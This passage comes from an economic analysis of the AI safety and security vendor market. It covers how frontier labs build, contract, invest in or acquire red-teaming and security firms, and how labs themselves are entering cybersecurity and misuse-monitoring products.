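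Anthropic wants to use the technology to make agents' work more secure, according to LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026). It had already done some of this work itself. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents a report, written with Pattern Labs (now Irregular), on processing users' data so that only servers verified as trustworthy can read it. One purpose was to protect Anthropic's own model weights.

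That earlier work also made Anthropic a better-informed buyer, which eases Arrow's paradox. A lab that has tried to build something can judge a specialist's version much better than one that hasn't, so building first can prepare a lab to acquire the specialist. In February, Opaque had named Anthropic among the companies that had "adopted and endorsed" confidential AI.

### Owning, investing and giving

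A lab can also acquire a safety vendor instead of building the work in-house or contracting for it. The lab starts with a finished product and an experienced team, then runs them as its own department. It no longer has to renegotiate a contract when its needs change, and it can share secrets with the team with less fear that they will reach a competitor. But it also takes on the drawbacks of ownership that Williamson described, including weaker incentives for staff who used to share in the profits.

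Buying a vendor that also works for rival labs has a further cost, because those labs may leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a red-teaming firm earns $10 million a year in profit from each of five labs, and that investors value it at ten times its yearly profit, or $500 million. If one lab buys it and the other four leave, only $10 million of yearly profit remains, worth $100 million. The buyer would have to value exclusive control at $400 million to justify the price. A security company could keep all five customers, so it can afford to pay the full $500 million.

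This may be why the labs have so far bought vendors that sold mostly to enterprises. It would also explain why Anthropic hired most of Humanloop's team, as reported in *Anthropic nabs Humanloop team as competition for enterprise AI talent heats up* (Bellan, 2025). Hiring a team can be cheaper than buying a business whose customers may leave. Three purchases are too few to establish a pattern, though, and OpenAI's reported interest in Goodfire at more than $5 billion suggests a lab will sometimes pay a great deal for control.

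Assessors differ from other safety vendors because a lab that bought one would get skilled staff and good tests but lose the outside opinion that made the assessor valuable.

A lab can also buy a small part of a vendor. Anthropic was one of several investors in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, and nineteen months later OpenAI let Goodfire into its training runs. Labs responded very differently to Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI, and the size of the stake explains only part of the difference. A lab that owns 2% of a vendor would gain just as much from a competitor's leaked secret as one that owns 49%. The risk depends on whether the investor can get at the secret, for instance through a board seat or an executive who works for both companies. OpenAI also has rules on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods for its embedded assessors, which may have made Goodfire's investors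 easier to accept.

Grants give the vendor even more freedom. In October 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI joined philanthropic funders in creating a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. Grants suit work that every lab could use but none would pay for alone, the coordination problem that De Fontenay and Hogendorn described. They are poorly suited to urgent tests before a launch, because the lab can't tell the researchers to put its test first.

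| Arrangement | What the lab gets | Can rivals still use the vendor? |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The agreed work | Yes |
| Grant | Research, often published for everyone | Yes |
| Small stake | A share of the profits, and perhaps some influence | Usually, if the investor can't see their secrets |
| Hiring the team | The staff and what they know | Only if the vendor survives |
| Acquisition | The staff, the product and control of both | Only if they trust the new owner |

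### A few labs or many enterprises

Safety vendors sell themselves to security companies partly because it is hard to stay independent. Suppose a testing firm spends $20 million a year and charges five labs $5 million each, which leaves a profit of $5 million. If one lab leaves, the profit disappears. Serving that lab costs little extra, so the firm would rather cut its price to $2 million than lose it. If the other labs then demand and get the same price, the firm takes in $10 million, half of what it spends.

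With 1,000 enterprises paying $25,000 each, the firm has the same revenue, but losing one cuts its profit by only 0.5%, so no single enterprise has much power over it.

A lab's bargaining power has limits. A $5 million bill is trivial to a company with revenue of tens of billions, and a lab with a launch in two weeks won't want to start again with a new tester. The lab can press hard only if another firm or its own staff can do the work. That is increasingly true of automated attacks, but much less true of an assessment by a respected outside evaluator.

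Suppliers of training data show that a company can build a large business by selling to a few labs. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which organises experts to write and mark training examples, had more than $1 billion in revenue in 2024. Its customers included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and it had grown without raising money from outside investors. Scale AI had $870 million in revenue. Both companies pay much of their revenue to the people who do the work, so their profits are lower than these figures.

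Labs buy data in huge quantities all year, but they buy many tests only when they have a new model. Google's planned spending with Scale in 2025 was more than 600 times the prize fund for Gray Swan's largest contest. The prize fund doesn't include Gray Swan's own fee, but even a fee many times the size of the fund would leave a very large gap. A testing firm is unlikely to grow as large as Surge by selling only tests to labs.

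A vendor that sells to enterprises instead needs many customers. Of the six commercial red-teaming platforms in Agent Security Index's comparison, only Enkrypt AI publishes its prices. Its most expensive standard plan costs $1,499 a month, and a vendor would need about 1,110 customers at that price to bring in $20 million a year. Larger companies negotiate their own terms and presumably pay more, but the vendor has to find them and persuade them to sign.

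Cisco and Palo Alto already have thousands of such customers and the staff to sell to them, as General Electric did with the CAT scanner, so a startup may earn more by selling itself to one of them than by competing. Of the six platforms in the comparison, Zscaler and Anaconda have each bought one, and CrowdStrike has agreed to buy a third. The other three, Gray Swan, Mindgard and Adversa AI, remain independent.

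### Products and features

Jonathan Care, an analyst at the research firm KuppingerCole, expects many of these products to be absorbed into larger ones. In *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), he compares the market to the early days of payment fraud detection, which he covered at Gartner. Vendors sold separate tools to recognise a customer's device, apply fixed rules or spot unusual behaviour. These tools became a real market only when buyers wanted to combine their signals and decide immediately whether to let a payment through.

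Care expects the same to happen with agents. The lasting product, in his view, will decide while an agent is working what it is allowed to do, taking into account whom it is acting for. He expects three other kinds of tool to become features of cloud, data or programming platforms:

- scanners that check a model's files for problems
- lists of the models and data that went into an AI product
- most tools that look for unsafe settings in a company's AI systems

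He thinks separate prompt-injection detectors are "on borrowed time", because gateways and the labs' own guardrails will absorb them.

The evidence on detectors mostly supports him. In BELLS-O, a free detector caught nearly as many prepared injections as Lakera's commercial one and raised far fewer false alarms, which makes it hard to charge much for detection alone. His confidence in products that control an agent's actions seems less well founded. Even if these products last, startups may lose the market to established suppliers such as Splunk.

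Investors are still funding some of these vendors. HiddenLayer raised $100 million in September 2026, largely to protect coding agents while they work (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). This is close to the kind of product Care expects to last, and the funding round fits his observation that investors are putting more money into fewer companies. Security funding rose by about 50% in the third quarter of 2026 while the number of deals fell. Gray Swan has also raised a Series A, usually a startup's first large funding round.

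A funding round is weak evidence that a vendor will stay independent. Promptfoo raised $18.4 million about eight months before OpenAI announced its purchase, and Opaque raised $24 million about eight months before Anthropic took it over. Investors want a profit, and a sale gives them one as surely as years of independent growth. Renewed contracts and profits would be much better evidence.

Gray Swan has more reason than most safety vendors to avoid being bought by a lab. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* now has 78 reports on models from competing developers, and the company keeps its test questions private so that labs can't train on them. If one of those developers bought Gray Swan, it would own the questions. Readers would then have little reason to trust the next ranking, and other labs could reasonably stop sponsoring Gray Swan's contests.

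### Labs as competitors

Labs are also starting to compete with the security companies that have been buying these vendors. In February 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Code Security, which looks for weaknesses in software. OpenAI made a similar tool, Codex Security, more widely available on the day it announced the Promptfoo deal. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, it held a separate session on the model's security abilities. Dotan and colleagues expect cyber-defence to become a major business for both labs. They cite a report that companies are moving security spending towards AI tools and away from older software, including Cisco's and SentinelOne's.

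Labs have also begun to sell protection for their customers' use of AI models. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that looks for misuse of its models, including by people using stolen customer logins. Some customers don't let Anthropic keep records of their conversations, which makes such misuse hard to detect. The system stores these records in cloud accounts that the customer controls. Anthropic designed it with more than 100 customers, including banks and hospitals, and planned to release it in stages from late 2026.

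An outside vendor would struggle to match Anthropic's monitoring, because Anthropic knows far more about how people misuse Claude. The bank would probably accept that monitoring and might then spend less on other monitoring. But it covers only Claude, so the bank would still need something else for the model it uses from a second lab and for its own rules.

The labs' new business may not keep growing at its current rate. One founder told Dotan and colleagues that many of the weaknesses these tools fix are in older systems. Companies may spend heavily for a few years while they repair old code, and much less afterward. Agents are a steadier source of work, because every new model, tool or instruction can introduce a weakness.
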